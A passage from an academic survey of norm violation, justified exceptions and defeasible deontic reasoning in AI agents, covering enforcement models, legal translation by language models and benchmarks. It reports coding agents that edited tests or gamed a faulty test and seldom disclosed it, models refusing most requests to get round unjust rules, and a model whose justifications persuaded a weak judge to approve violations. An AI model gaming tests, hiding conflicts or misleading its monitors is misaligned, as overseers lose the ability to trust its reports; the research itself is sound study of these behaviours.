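| Type | Example | What the agent wants | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | To escape notice and the fine | Sanction, and an audit that may improve monitoring |
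| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | To have the fine waived | Waiver or reduction of the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post images of breastfeeding that a platform bans as explicit | To be seen, accept the ban and change the rule | Sanction, and a record for those who review the rule |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that he can afford to ignore the law | To be seen and fined | Sanction, with no say in reviewing the rule |

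The platform bans the activists even if they are right about the rule, but also passes their reasons to someone who can change it. The agent that gave up its Leipzig funding to stay on Waikiki beach would be a direct violator, since that type includes agents who think the gain is worth the sanction.

### Keeping the breach on record

Slavkovik and colleagues keep the norms apart from the *enforcement policy*, which specifies the sanctions and the arguments that can reduce them. The institution handles each case in three stages:

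1. *Monitoring.* It works out which norms applied and whether the agent broke any. If the agent offers a justification that survives checking, and the policy allows a waiver, the institution waives the sanction but keeps the breach on record.
2. *Assessment.* It gives every other breach one type. A breach is unintentional if the institution accepts an excuse for it. It is civil disobedience if the agent announced it, explained it convincingly as a protest and accepted the sanction. It is trolling if the agent announced it, gave no reason, behaved provocatively and wanted the sanction. Anything else is a direct violation.
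3. *Dispatch.* It applies the response for that type. Unintentional breaches usually get a milder response, and may lead the institution to publicise its norms better.

A "justified exception" is therefore a violation that the institution excuses, not an exception in the sense used so far. The taxi with the sick passenger still violates the limit, but the institution waives the fine. An exempt ambulance would not violate the limit, so its case would end at monitoring. Recording the waived violations is useful because a long list of them may indicate that the norm needs an exception.

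The assessment stage has a gap, because it never checks whether the breach was intentional. In another of the paper's examples, a household robot with a low battery goes to charge instead of fetching its owner a third beer. The paper calls this a direct violation. But if the institution accepts the low battery as an excuse, its own rules classify the breach as unintentional.

### What an argument graph can supply

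Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument an agent can offer. A *justification* gives reasons why the institution should not sanction the agent. An *excuse* shows that obeying was out of the agent's control. An *explanation* shows how the violation came about. They use this last term for the arguments of civil disobedients, who don't ask to escape the sanction.

To see what the 2008 schemes could contribute, suppose the institution sanctions violations by default:

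⟨{`not(waived(obliged(G)))`}, {`violated(obliged(G))`}, {`sanctioned(obliged(G))`}, {}, {}⟩

A higher-ranking norm can justify a violation. The taxi can argue that it has a duty to get the passenger to hospital, that this duty outranks the speed limit, and that the two conflict. These are the premises of the repaired priority scheme, and the designer can add a scheme that infers `waived` from them. However, `higherPriority` originally expressed what the *agent* values. A waiver has to use the institution's ranking, or the taxi could excuse itself by ranking punctuality above safety.

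An excuse works as an undercut. It disputes neither the norm nor the violation, but blocks the step from the violation to the full sanction, for instance because the brakes failed. The 2008 schemes have no predicates for what an agent could do or know, so the designer has to add them. (A permission acts earlier, on the obligation or on the step to the violation.)

Explaining a recorded violation does not defend it. The agent can give the arguments that led it to act, but none of them attacks the sanction. A protester's explanation also includes an argument against the norm itself, which matters to the people who can change the norm.

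Justification and excuse can overlap. *Representing Excuses in Social Dependence Networks* (Boella, Broersen and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes five classes of excuse, including the norm-based excuse, which rests on priorities between conflicting norms. The taxi's argument would also fit that class. The distinction matters because a justification can cancel the fine, while an excuse normally only softens the response. The taxi's argument seems to be a justification, because the taxi could have driven slowly and chose not to.

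Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, consider machines that refuse their users' orders. They say a justification must show not only why the machine decided as it did, but also why another decision would not have been possible. The janitor's single extension contains the reasons for opening the cupboard, but it doesn't rule out a spare mop downstairs. To meet this standard, he would have to add the other plans his planner found and what was wrong with each.

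Users could also override some refusals. A passenger could order a taxi to make an illegal U-turn if she understood that it was illegal and accepted liability, though disputes about norms would need a dialogue first. She could not override a refusal that protects other people.

### Choosing to disobey openly

An agent that knows how the institution will respond can take that response into account. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* adapts a model from the philosopher Chris Tucker, in which the agent compares its options in pairs and gives each option two weights in every comparison. The *justifying weight* measures how strongly the agent's reasons support the option, and the *requiring weight* measures how strongly those reasons count against choosing the other option. An option is acceptable against a rival if its justifying weight is at least as great as the rival's requiring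 weight.

The paper applies this to the banned images, with weights chosen for illustration:

| Comparison | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|
| Post openly, rather than obey | 8 | 5 |
| Obey, rather than post openly | 4 | 3 |
| Post openly, rather than covertly | 6 | 4 |
| Post covertly, rather than openly | 3 | 4 |

Posting openly is acceptable against obeying because 8 is at least 3, but obeying is not acceptable against posting openly because 4 is less than 5. The same test favours open over covert posting, so the agent posts openly. If several options had been acceptable, the agent would have ranked them by a separate *commending weight*.

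Unlike a single utility score, requiring and justifying weights distinguish an option the agent may choose from one it must choose. They can also rule out both options in a pair, when each option's requiring weight exceeds the other's justifying weight. The paper does not cover that case, though an agent with two incompatible promises might well face it.

The result depends on how severe the sanction is. Avoiding a ban contributes 2 to the justifying weight of obeying. If longer bans raised this contribution to 3, the total justifying weight would be 5 and obeying would also be acceptable.

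### Legitimacy before sanctions

An agent can reasonably consider the sanction when it decides what to do. But Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, hold that the sanction does not affect whether a violation is legitimate. Legitimacy should determine the sanction, not the other way round. Otherwise a town could make it illegitimate to speed to hospital just by raising the fine.

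Their criteria come from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who associated three claims to validity with whatever people say in public. Suppose a driverless car crosses to the wrong side of the road to avoid a collision. Its action is *objectively* valid if a collision really was imminent, *subjectively* valid if the car believed one was, and *practically* valid if the action was justified in context. It would not be practically valid if the car risked several head-on collisions to avoid a scrape. In principle, a legitimate violation meets all three criteria.

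Singh and Singh apply the tests to five reasons for breaking a norm: the agent's own interest, a client's interest, personal values, the public interest and protest. They use court decisions as evidence of how people judge such reasons when something is at stake. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1910), a man caught in a storm with his family tied his boat to a stranger's dock, and the dock owner's employee untied it. The Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified using the dock. A client's interest justifies a violation only within limits. The US Supreme Court let a therapist keep notes of her sessions confidential, but California's Supreme Court allowed a murdered woman's parents to sue over a psychiatrist's failure to warn them of his patient's plan to kill her.

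They also draw a limit from the law of negligence. An agent has no duty to break a norm if it could not foresee the harm from following it, or if the link between following the norm and the harm is too tenuous.

Some of the cases support the criteria less well than others. Singh and Singh treat Muhammad Ali's refusal to join the army as a legitimate protest, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the draft board had given no reason for denying him an exemption. They cite a baker's refusal to make a cake for a same-sex wedding as an example of a practically invalid violation, but the Supreme Court ruled for the baker because state officials had shown hostility to his religion. Neither ruling decided whether the violation was legitimate.

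The criteria fit into an argument scheme in which an agent ought to protect its client's interest, breaking a certain norm is one way to do so, and the agent should therefore break the norm. The three tests are its critical questions. A banker who breaks the lending rules to earn a year-end bonus fails the practical test, but one who does it for a client may pass all three.

In another example, a volunteer overstates a poor client's income on a loan application. If he does it to help her buy an expensive house, he may be sincere, but the repayments may not be in her interest. Singh and Singh say the same act may pass all three tests if he does it to offset the bank's bias against minorities. That seems too generous, because offsetting the bias does not reduce her repayments.

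### Exceptions that suit the agent

The volunteer's case also illustrates the main objection to letting agents argue for exceptions to norms, which is that they can argue for self-serving exceptions too. If the same act is legitimate for one reason and not for another, an agent that wants to break a norm only has to give the legitimate reason.

An agent can also say nothing about a violation, and an institution that sorts violations by the agent's stated reasons then learns little. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave coding agents 20 small tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. The agents had to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but the task counted as accepted only when all the tests passed. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of episodes, either by editing the tests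 or by writing code to satisfy the faulty one. These three models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of episodes but clearly disclosed it in only 27%. Two Claude models never cheated.

In a later, exploratory run of that study with seven models, Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, and no agent cheated in 280 episodes. The sentence in effect supplies a missing `higherPriority` fact. This leaves less room for convenient interpretations, but only in conflicts that somebody has foreseen.

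A stricter test for exceptions can also prevent unjustified violations. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had agents built on language models walk around a simulated town. Before breaking a rule, an agent scores how legitimate the violation would be, based on whether obeying would cause real harm, whether a smaller violation would be enough, and whether a lawful alternative exists. If the score is below the agent's threshold, it must obey the rule. Pedestrians who were 15 minutes late for a meeting and had just watched others jaywalk did so at a rate of 0.04, compared with 0.39 without the threshold and 0.58 for an ordinary agent. During a fire, the test also kept agents from breaking rules unrelated to escaping.

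But the agent's own language model does the scoring, so the agent is only restraining itself and the institution has no independent check. The model also sets the threshold based on the agent's personality, with a lower threshold for risk-takers. Yehia and colleagues did not test disputed emergencies, where a self-serving argument would be most useful to the agent.

An institution could check the justification itself. The architecture with four types puts the burden of proof on the agent, since a breach with an unproven justification counts as a direct violation by default. But the minimum check is weak because it only requires the argument to be relevant, consistent with the recorded account of events, and not contradicted by reliable evidence. If the taxi supplies that account and there were no other witnesses, it can invent a passenger with chest pains. In the 2008 format, the designer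 should make the emergency a premise rather than a default and require independent evidence for it.

Exceptions can have defeaters too. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a rule against stopping on the road. The rule has an exception for taxis, but the exception fails when the taxi is not in service. An empty taxi that stops to save time therefore cannot use the exception to justify stopping.

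An institution that establishes the breach before it reads the justification has some protection against persuasive arguments, because the breach at least stays on record if the justification misleads it. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that a small language model trained to act against its later instructions produced plausible justifications for breaking them. These justifications sometimes persuaded a weak judge to approve violations it had caught when it saw only the answers, though they rarely persuaded a stronger judge.

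The moral philosopher Bernard Gert suggested another test, which Slavkovik, Yu and their co-authors discuss but do not build into their assessment. A violation is strongly justifiable if every impartial agent would publicly allow it, and weakly justifiable if only some would. The banker could hardly want everyone to know that bankers may bend the rules for a bonus. The test does not settle whether a weakly justifiable violation should be allowed, which is where an institution most needs help.

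Building agents that never argue for exceptions would prevent self-serving ones, but it would also rule out justified ones. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked language models to help users get round rules that were unjust, came from an illegitimate authority, were unfairly applied or allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the requests, although in 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reason against the rule. Helping a user break a rule differs from breaking one oneself, but an agent that treated its own norms this way would keep the taxi at the speed limit despite the sick passenger.

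It remains unclear how to settle a disagreement between the agent and the institution about whether an exception was legitimate. Singh and Singh suggest asking a person in difficult cases, but their subjective test depends on what the machine believed, and they give no method for checking this. Slavkovik, Yu and their co-authors assume that the institution makes no mistakes, and leave appeals to future work. If the institution wrongly rejects the taxi's account of the emergency, it records a direct violation and imposes the fine, and the taxi cannot contest either.

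## What running systems show about defeasible norms

Most learning agents used to test defeasible norms use defeasible deontic logic, the rule system with the ⊗ operator for reparation. Its rules hold unless other rules defeat them, so they resemble the repaired 2008 schemes closely enough for the test results to be relevant to those schemes.

### A supervisor for a game-playing agent

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) attach such rules to an agent trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a score. Their test case is the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase him. Eating a power pellet scares the ghosts and lets him eat them for extra points, so an agent trained on the score alone learns to hunt them. A norm forbids eating any ghost in the "vegan"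 version of the game, but covers only the blue ghost in the "vegetarian" version.

The norms take effect after training, through a supervisor that works as follows at each move:

1. It translates the current state of the game and the norms into defeasible deontic logic.
2. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which moves comply.
3. The agent picks whichever of these moves it has learned to value most.

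In this system, the agent never treats an obligation as a fact about the maze, so the honouring scheme's problem of wishful thinking cannot arise. The agent also cannot violate a norm to gain points, because it compares scores only among compliant moves. The norms can change without retraining, which Neufeld and colleagues give as one reason for choosing this logic.

The prover uses a ranking of norms to resolve conflicts between them. If two opposing norms are not ranked against each other, it derives neither obligation, so neither rules out a move and the agent does whatever earns the most points. This hardly matters in Pac-Man, but an agent that had made incompatible promises to two customers would keep the more profitable one.

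To apply a contrary-to-duty norm, a supervisor needs only the current state if that state shows whether the norm's condition holds, as with the norm that a van in the yard must have its lights on. If the condition is an earlier breach, the supervisor also needs a log of past actions, because the maze may look the same whether or not Pac-Man ate a ghost a minute ago.

The hardest states are those in which every move violates a norm. A filter that removes all forbidden moves then leaves the agent with none, just as the warehouse robot had no action that satisfied both of its hard constraints. Neufeld and colleagues list such states among the problems their approach has to handle. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilds the supervisor in answer set programming, a form of logic programming. A weak constraint is a condition that the solver may break for a penalty, and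 the solver looks for the answer with the lowest total penalty. A cornered Pac-Man therefore gets the move with the lowest penalty, although someone still has to set the penalties.

In that study, the agent trained on 250 games, and each supervisor then ran for 1,000 games. The rebuilt version also needed a less obvious norm that forbids Pac-Man to stop where a ghost could walk into him, because he can eat a ghost that way without moving. He might still eat a ghost occasionally. The norm against eating ghosts is about an outcome, but the supervisor can only permit or forbid Pac-Man's moves and does not control the ghosts.

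A supervisor that checks one move at a time can also let the agent get into a situation where every available move violates a norm. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the supervisor during training instead and punishes the agent for each violation the supervisor finds, so the agent can learn to avoid such situations. The test used a miniature maze with a single ghost because the learning method could not handle the full game. The norm required Pac-Man to be benevolent, and further rules specified that eating a person is not benevolent and what counts as eating a person. According to the paper, the method works whatever the size of the punishment. The agent therefore has to treat avoiding violations as a separate objective from scoring points. If it simply subtracted punishments from its score, a punishment of 100 would not deter it from eating a ghost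 worth 200.

### Training with penalties

A restraining bolt, a device from research on safe reinforcement learning, monitors the sequence of events and gives the agent extra rewards when the sequence satisfies a given formula. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) reverse this, so that the agent minimises penalties for violations instead of collecting rewards for compliance. Their case studies cover contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and obligations that extend over time.

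The robot at the cold store shows why the reversal matters for contrary-to-duty norms. Suppose it earns 2 points for keeping the door shut and 5 for reporting an open door. It does best by opening the door and reporting itself. Suppose instead that it loses 10 points for an open door and a further 5 for failing to report one. It then loses nothing if it keeps the door shut, 10 points if it opens the door and reports it, and 15 if it opens the door without reporting it. This is the right order, and it stays the same for any two penalties.

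But with these penalties, the robot will break a norm whenever doing so gains more points than it loses. If leaving the door open saves work worth 12 points, the robot will leave it open and file its report. According to an article on AIhub, a website about AI research, designers have to find the penalties by trial and error, which becomes unwieldy when norms conflict. They must also retrain the agent whenever a norm changes, and they have no guarantee that the highest-scoring policy is also the one with the fewest violations. The article presents a successor, *ordered* normative restraining bolts, which treats each norm as a separate objective to address these limitations.

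Whether to use a filter or training depends on what the agent will face. A hospital whose rules change monthly would do better with a filter, which also produces a proof of why a move was forbidden. An agent that has to plan around a violation ten moves ahead needs the norms in its training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* allows both, since the supervisor can keep monitoring the agent it helped to train.

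### Translating legal text into rules

Pac-Man's norms are short, but a real code of conduct runs to hundreds of pages, and large encoding projects suggest that an experienced person encodes only four or five pages a day. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) tried to speed this up with language models. They took three paragraphs about handling complaints from the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code and divided them into 22 snippets. The prompt contained instructions and three worked examples.

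They judged the output by six questions. The first asks whether the rules cover everything in the snippet. The other five apply to each rule in turn and ask whether it is valid in form, correct in meaning, right about what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, right in its conditions, and sensible in its names. A rule that fails one question automatically fails all the later ones. If *l* is a snippet, *R* the set of rules generated from it, and *Q*ᵢ(*r*) is 1 when rule *r* passes question *i* and 0 otherwise, the score is

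S(*l*) = *m*(*l*) × (1/|*R*|) × Σ over *r* in *R* of (*Q*₂(*r*) + … + *Q*₆(*r*))/5

where *m*(*l*) is 1 if the rules are complete and ½ if they are not. Suppose a model writes two rules, one perfect and one that turns a permission into an obligation. The perfect rule gets 1. The other passes two questions out of five and gets 0.4, so the snippet scores 0.7, or 0.35 if something is also missing.

Horner and colleagues also compared the output with 52 rules that experts had written. A generated rule counts as a full match if its conditions and conclusion mean the same as an expert rule's. Precision is the share of generated rules that match, and recall is the share of expert rules that the model found.

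| Model and method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| o3, one snippet at a time | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, one snippet at a time | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, all snippets at once | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 44 other snippets | 80% | 69% |

Even the best runs missed 16 of the 52 rules. Precision is probably better than it looks, because the comparison counts a rule as wrong if the experts left it out, even when the text supports it. For example, the code requires a supplier to explain its priorities to a customer who asks for urgent treatment. Some models wrote a rule for this, which lowered their precision because the experts had not written one.

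The models labelled obligations, prohibitions and permissions correctly in every comparison with the expert rules. Most of their mistakes concerned how defeasible rules interact. The code allows a supplier to close a complaint only with the customer's consent or after following certain clauses. One output had four rules permitting closure but none forbidding it otherwise. The permissions had no prohibition to override, so a supplier could close any complaint. Another output included the prohibition, but applied it only if the customer had not consented and the supplier had not followed any of the clauses. An agent would have to rule out every exception before concluding that closure is forbidden, which defeasible rules are supposed to make unnecessary.

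The models also used inconsistent names. The experts always wrote `resolvable15Days`, but the models wrote `resolveIn15Days`, `resolvedBy15Days` or `cannotResolveIn15Days`. A theorem prover treats these as unrelated, just as the 2008 algorithms treated `flew` and `not(flew)`. The models also invented a condition meaning "the supplier has complied with clause 8.2.1(c)", but their translation of that clause had no rule that could establish it, so the rule that relied on the condition could never apply. When given the names already in use, the models reused them, often where they did not belong.

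The study left out the ranking of rules because the chosen paragraphs seldom need one. Suppose one rule prohibits closing a complaint and another permits closing it with consent. If neither rule outranks the other, they block each other in defeasible deontic logic, and the permission cannot be derived. Closing the complaint is then only weakly permitted, meaning that no prohibition on it can be derived. That is enough for a supplier who wants to avoid a fine, but other duties may depend on an explicit permission, as in the case of the sisters who stayed in Italy.

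The expert rules are also open to dispute. Horner and colleagues report that three experienced coders independently translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act, and only about 3% of their rules agreed, even counting rules with different wording but the same meaning as matches. After the coders settled on a common vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. A difference between a model's rules and the expert rules may therefore be a mistake or just another interpretation of the law.

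*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) divides the task differently, using a language model to translate traffic rules into Prolog in four stages. The model first writes down who does what, under which conditions, whether it is allowed, and any stated exception. It then fills in what the rule leaves implicit, maps the result to logic with a short explanation, and produces the program. Recording exceptions separately seems a good precaution against the mistakes about closing complaints, though it only catches exceptions that the text states explicitly.

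### Testing language models on norms

An agent could also skip the translation and let a language model apply the written rules directly. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on 6,232 tasks about American taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law. A model either answers outright or writes a Prolog program that a solver runs.

On the hardest tax calculations, o3 got the best result, 44.4%, by writing programs without examples. On the hardest baggage cases, it got 37.8% by answering outright and 18.5% by writing programs, but 90.8% when it saw example programs first. So neither approach is better in general. In the housing cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 always got wrong, over 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, the models more often used the right rule but got facts wrong, such as a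 taxpayer's filing status.

Scores also depend on how a model accesses the law. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) put the statute in a file that the model could search with command-line tools. On the hard tax calculations, GPT-5.2's score rose from 30% to 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36% to 54%, but the score of the smaller Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%. The GPT models ran with extended reasoning switched off. These are the newest proprietary models in either study, but stronger ones have appeared since, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

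*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tests the logic of obligation, whereas applying a tax code mostly tests whether a model can find and follow rules. The tests comprise 640 one-step inferences and 480 syllogisms. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues ran them on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Llama 3 models and Phi-4, all from 2024. GPT-4o judged 84% of the one-step inferences correctly without examples and 97% with them.

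Most of the models did badly at inferring "permitted" from "obligatory", yet they tended to accept the equivalent inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". This is partly due to the wording. GPT-4o would not infer from a duty to look after your health that you "can choose to" do so, because having a choice suggests that you may also decline. That is a reasonable reading, so the test may be at fault rather than the model.

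One of the syllogisms has the premises that Mia must submit assignments if she is a first-year student, and that she is not a first-year student. Ozeki and colleagues count it as a mistake to conclude that she need not submit any, since some other rule might require it. They are right in classical logic. But an agent that has the full list of norms and finds no other rule requiring her to submit may conclude that Mia is weakly permitted not to. A test for agents with defeasible norms would have to specify whether the list is complete.

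*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the violation scheme, because the task is to find the cases that could reveal a breach. One rule is that if it is sunny, the guard must unlock the door. Each card shows the weather on one side and the guard's behaviour on the other, and the visible sides read "sunny", "rainy", "unlocking the door" and "leaving". The correct choice is to turn over "sunny" and "leaving", which gpt-oss-120b and two Qwen3 models did. Gemma-3-27b and Llama-3.3-70b turned over "sunny" and "unlocking the door", although a guard who unlocks the door cannot be breaking the rule. The paper presents this case as an example of errors, so it does not show how often each model fails.

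None of the inference patterns that Ozeki and colleagues test involves a contrary-to-duty norm or a conflict. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), which examines how words like "must" affect models' moral judgments, calls it essential to examine how models resolve conflicts of obligations. The coding agents that found a test contradicting their specification faced such a conflict, and one sentence about priority stopped the cheating. But that experiment measured behaviour, and an agent may recognise which instruction prevails and still not follow it.

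For contrary-to-duty norms, *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) pairs a language model with a theorem prover and lets the user choose the logic. One option is the system of Carmo and Jones, which separates ideal from actual obligations. A proof in that system guarantees that a conclusion follows from its rules, but the rules themselves can be wrong. In one example, they imply that a student has a duty to get a C while a B is still available.

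A useful test could be small, since the three rules about fences at holiday cottages are enough to distinguish an exception from a contrary-to-duty norm. A model that applies them correctly should find a violation for an inland cottage with a white fence, none for a seaside cottage with a white fence, and a different violation for a seaside cottage with a brown fence.

### Explanations built from arguments

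Argument systems can derive an explanation from the reasoning that produced the conclusion, whereas a model's answer about a fence comes with whatever reasons the model generates. Yu and Lu (2024) do this for designers of self-driving cars in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*. Their system, LeSAC, is a version of ASPIC+ in which norms rest on legal or ethical principles, and a ranking of the principles settles conflicts. They prove that LeSAC meets the closure and consistency conditions violated in the example of the janitor's silent alarm.

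The system explains a conclusion by listing the norms in the argument for it and the principle behind the last of those norms. It gives the same information for an accepted argument that defends the conclusion, and adds how the principles rank. In one example, Roger is the only passenger in a self-driving car. One norm gives the only passenger the responsibilities of a driver, and another requires drivers to be sober. A third norm allows passengers not to be sober, but the principle behind it ranks lower. The system explains why Roger must be sober by citing the two norms about drivers and the principle that a driver must be able to control the car.

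Roger is unlikely to be satisfied with this explanation, because he has probably heard that passengers may drink. Yu and Lu say that a good explanation should include the reasons for rejecting alternatives, but this one leaves out the permission. The argument that defends the conclusion is the original argument with one more step, so it adds nothing. Including the defeated argument would fix this.

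The printed norms also don't connect, because one concludes that Roger *ought to be* the driver, while the other applies only if he *is* the driver. The honouring scheme would connect them by assuming that he complies. It seems better to make the first a constitutive norm, so that someone who is the only passenger counts as the driver.

Yu and Lu leave out undercuts, because an undercut succeeds whatever the ranking, and they see no basis for that in law. Anyone who thinks a norm does not apply must instead put forward a higher-ranking norm for the opposite conclusion. This works when only one argument supports the obligation. But suppose the borrower whose library loan was extended has also promised a friend to return the book on Friday. An undercut removes the library's deadline and leaves the promise in force. A norm concluding that she has no obligation to return the book on Friday attacks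 both arguments. If it also ranks above the promise, it cancels that too, although the promise has nothing to do with the library.

Agents can also exchange arguments. Panisson, McBurney and Bordini (2021), in *A computational model of argumentation schemes for multi-agent systems*, point out that argumentation gives agents a more expressive way to communicate as well as a way to reason. If a courier agent and a customer's agent share a set of schemes, the courier can say which scheme excuses a late delivery, and the customer's agent can go straight to the assumptions that might fail.

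### The cost of writing the schemes

The designers of the 2008 format conceded that somebody has to write a scheme for every situation the agent is to reason about. Writing the schemes about norms in general takes little work. There are perhaps two dozen of them, even with all the repairs, and because they contain variables, they apply equally well to a janitor and a courier.

Knowledge specific to each job takes the most work to encode. The robot that had to file a signed report could not detect that filing nothing was a breach, because no one had encoded the fact that a signed report is a report. The office agent needed a special scheme for goods that were both bought and faulty. Rules with several premises, as in defeasible deontic logic, remove the need for that scheme, and a planner can compute the effects of actions. But encoding a 300-page hospital manual at five pages a day would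 still take one person 60 working days, and adding the knowledge the manual leaves unstated would take longer.

Language models can clearly reduce this work. They produce a draft in minutes, and a good share of the rules in it are right. People then have to check the draft, and *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) divides the work this way for European data protection law. Checking is slow too, although a simple program could find several of the errors in the telecommunications rules. It could list every condition that no rule or sensor can establish, which would expose the dead reference to clause 8.2.1(c). It could also list every permission with no obligation to cancel, which would expose the missing prohibition on closing complaints. But someone would still have to read the original text to find a duty that the model omitted and no other rule mentions.

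The links that the manual takes for granted are harder to draft in advance, since nobody knows which ones the agent will need. When the agent needs to know whether a fence counts as a garden structure, for instance, it could ask a language model. It can record the answer as `testifies(model, entails(fence, structure))` and apply the testimony scheme, as it did with Ben and Clara. It should not store the answer as a fact, because the repaired schemes protect facts from attack. If a planning officer later shows that the model is unreliable about local building rules, this undercuts the step from its testimony to the conclusion, and any violation that rested on that conclusion disappears too.
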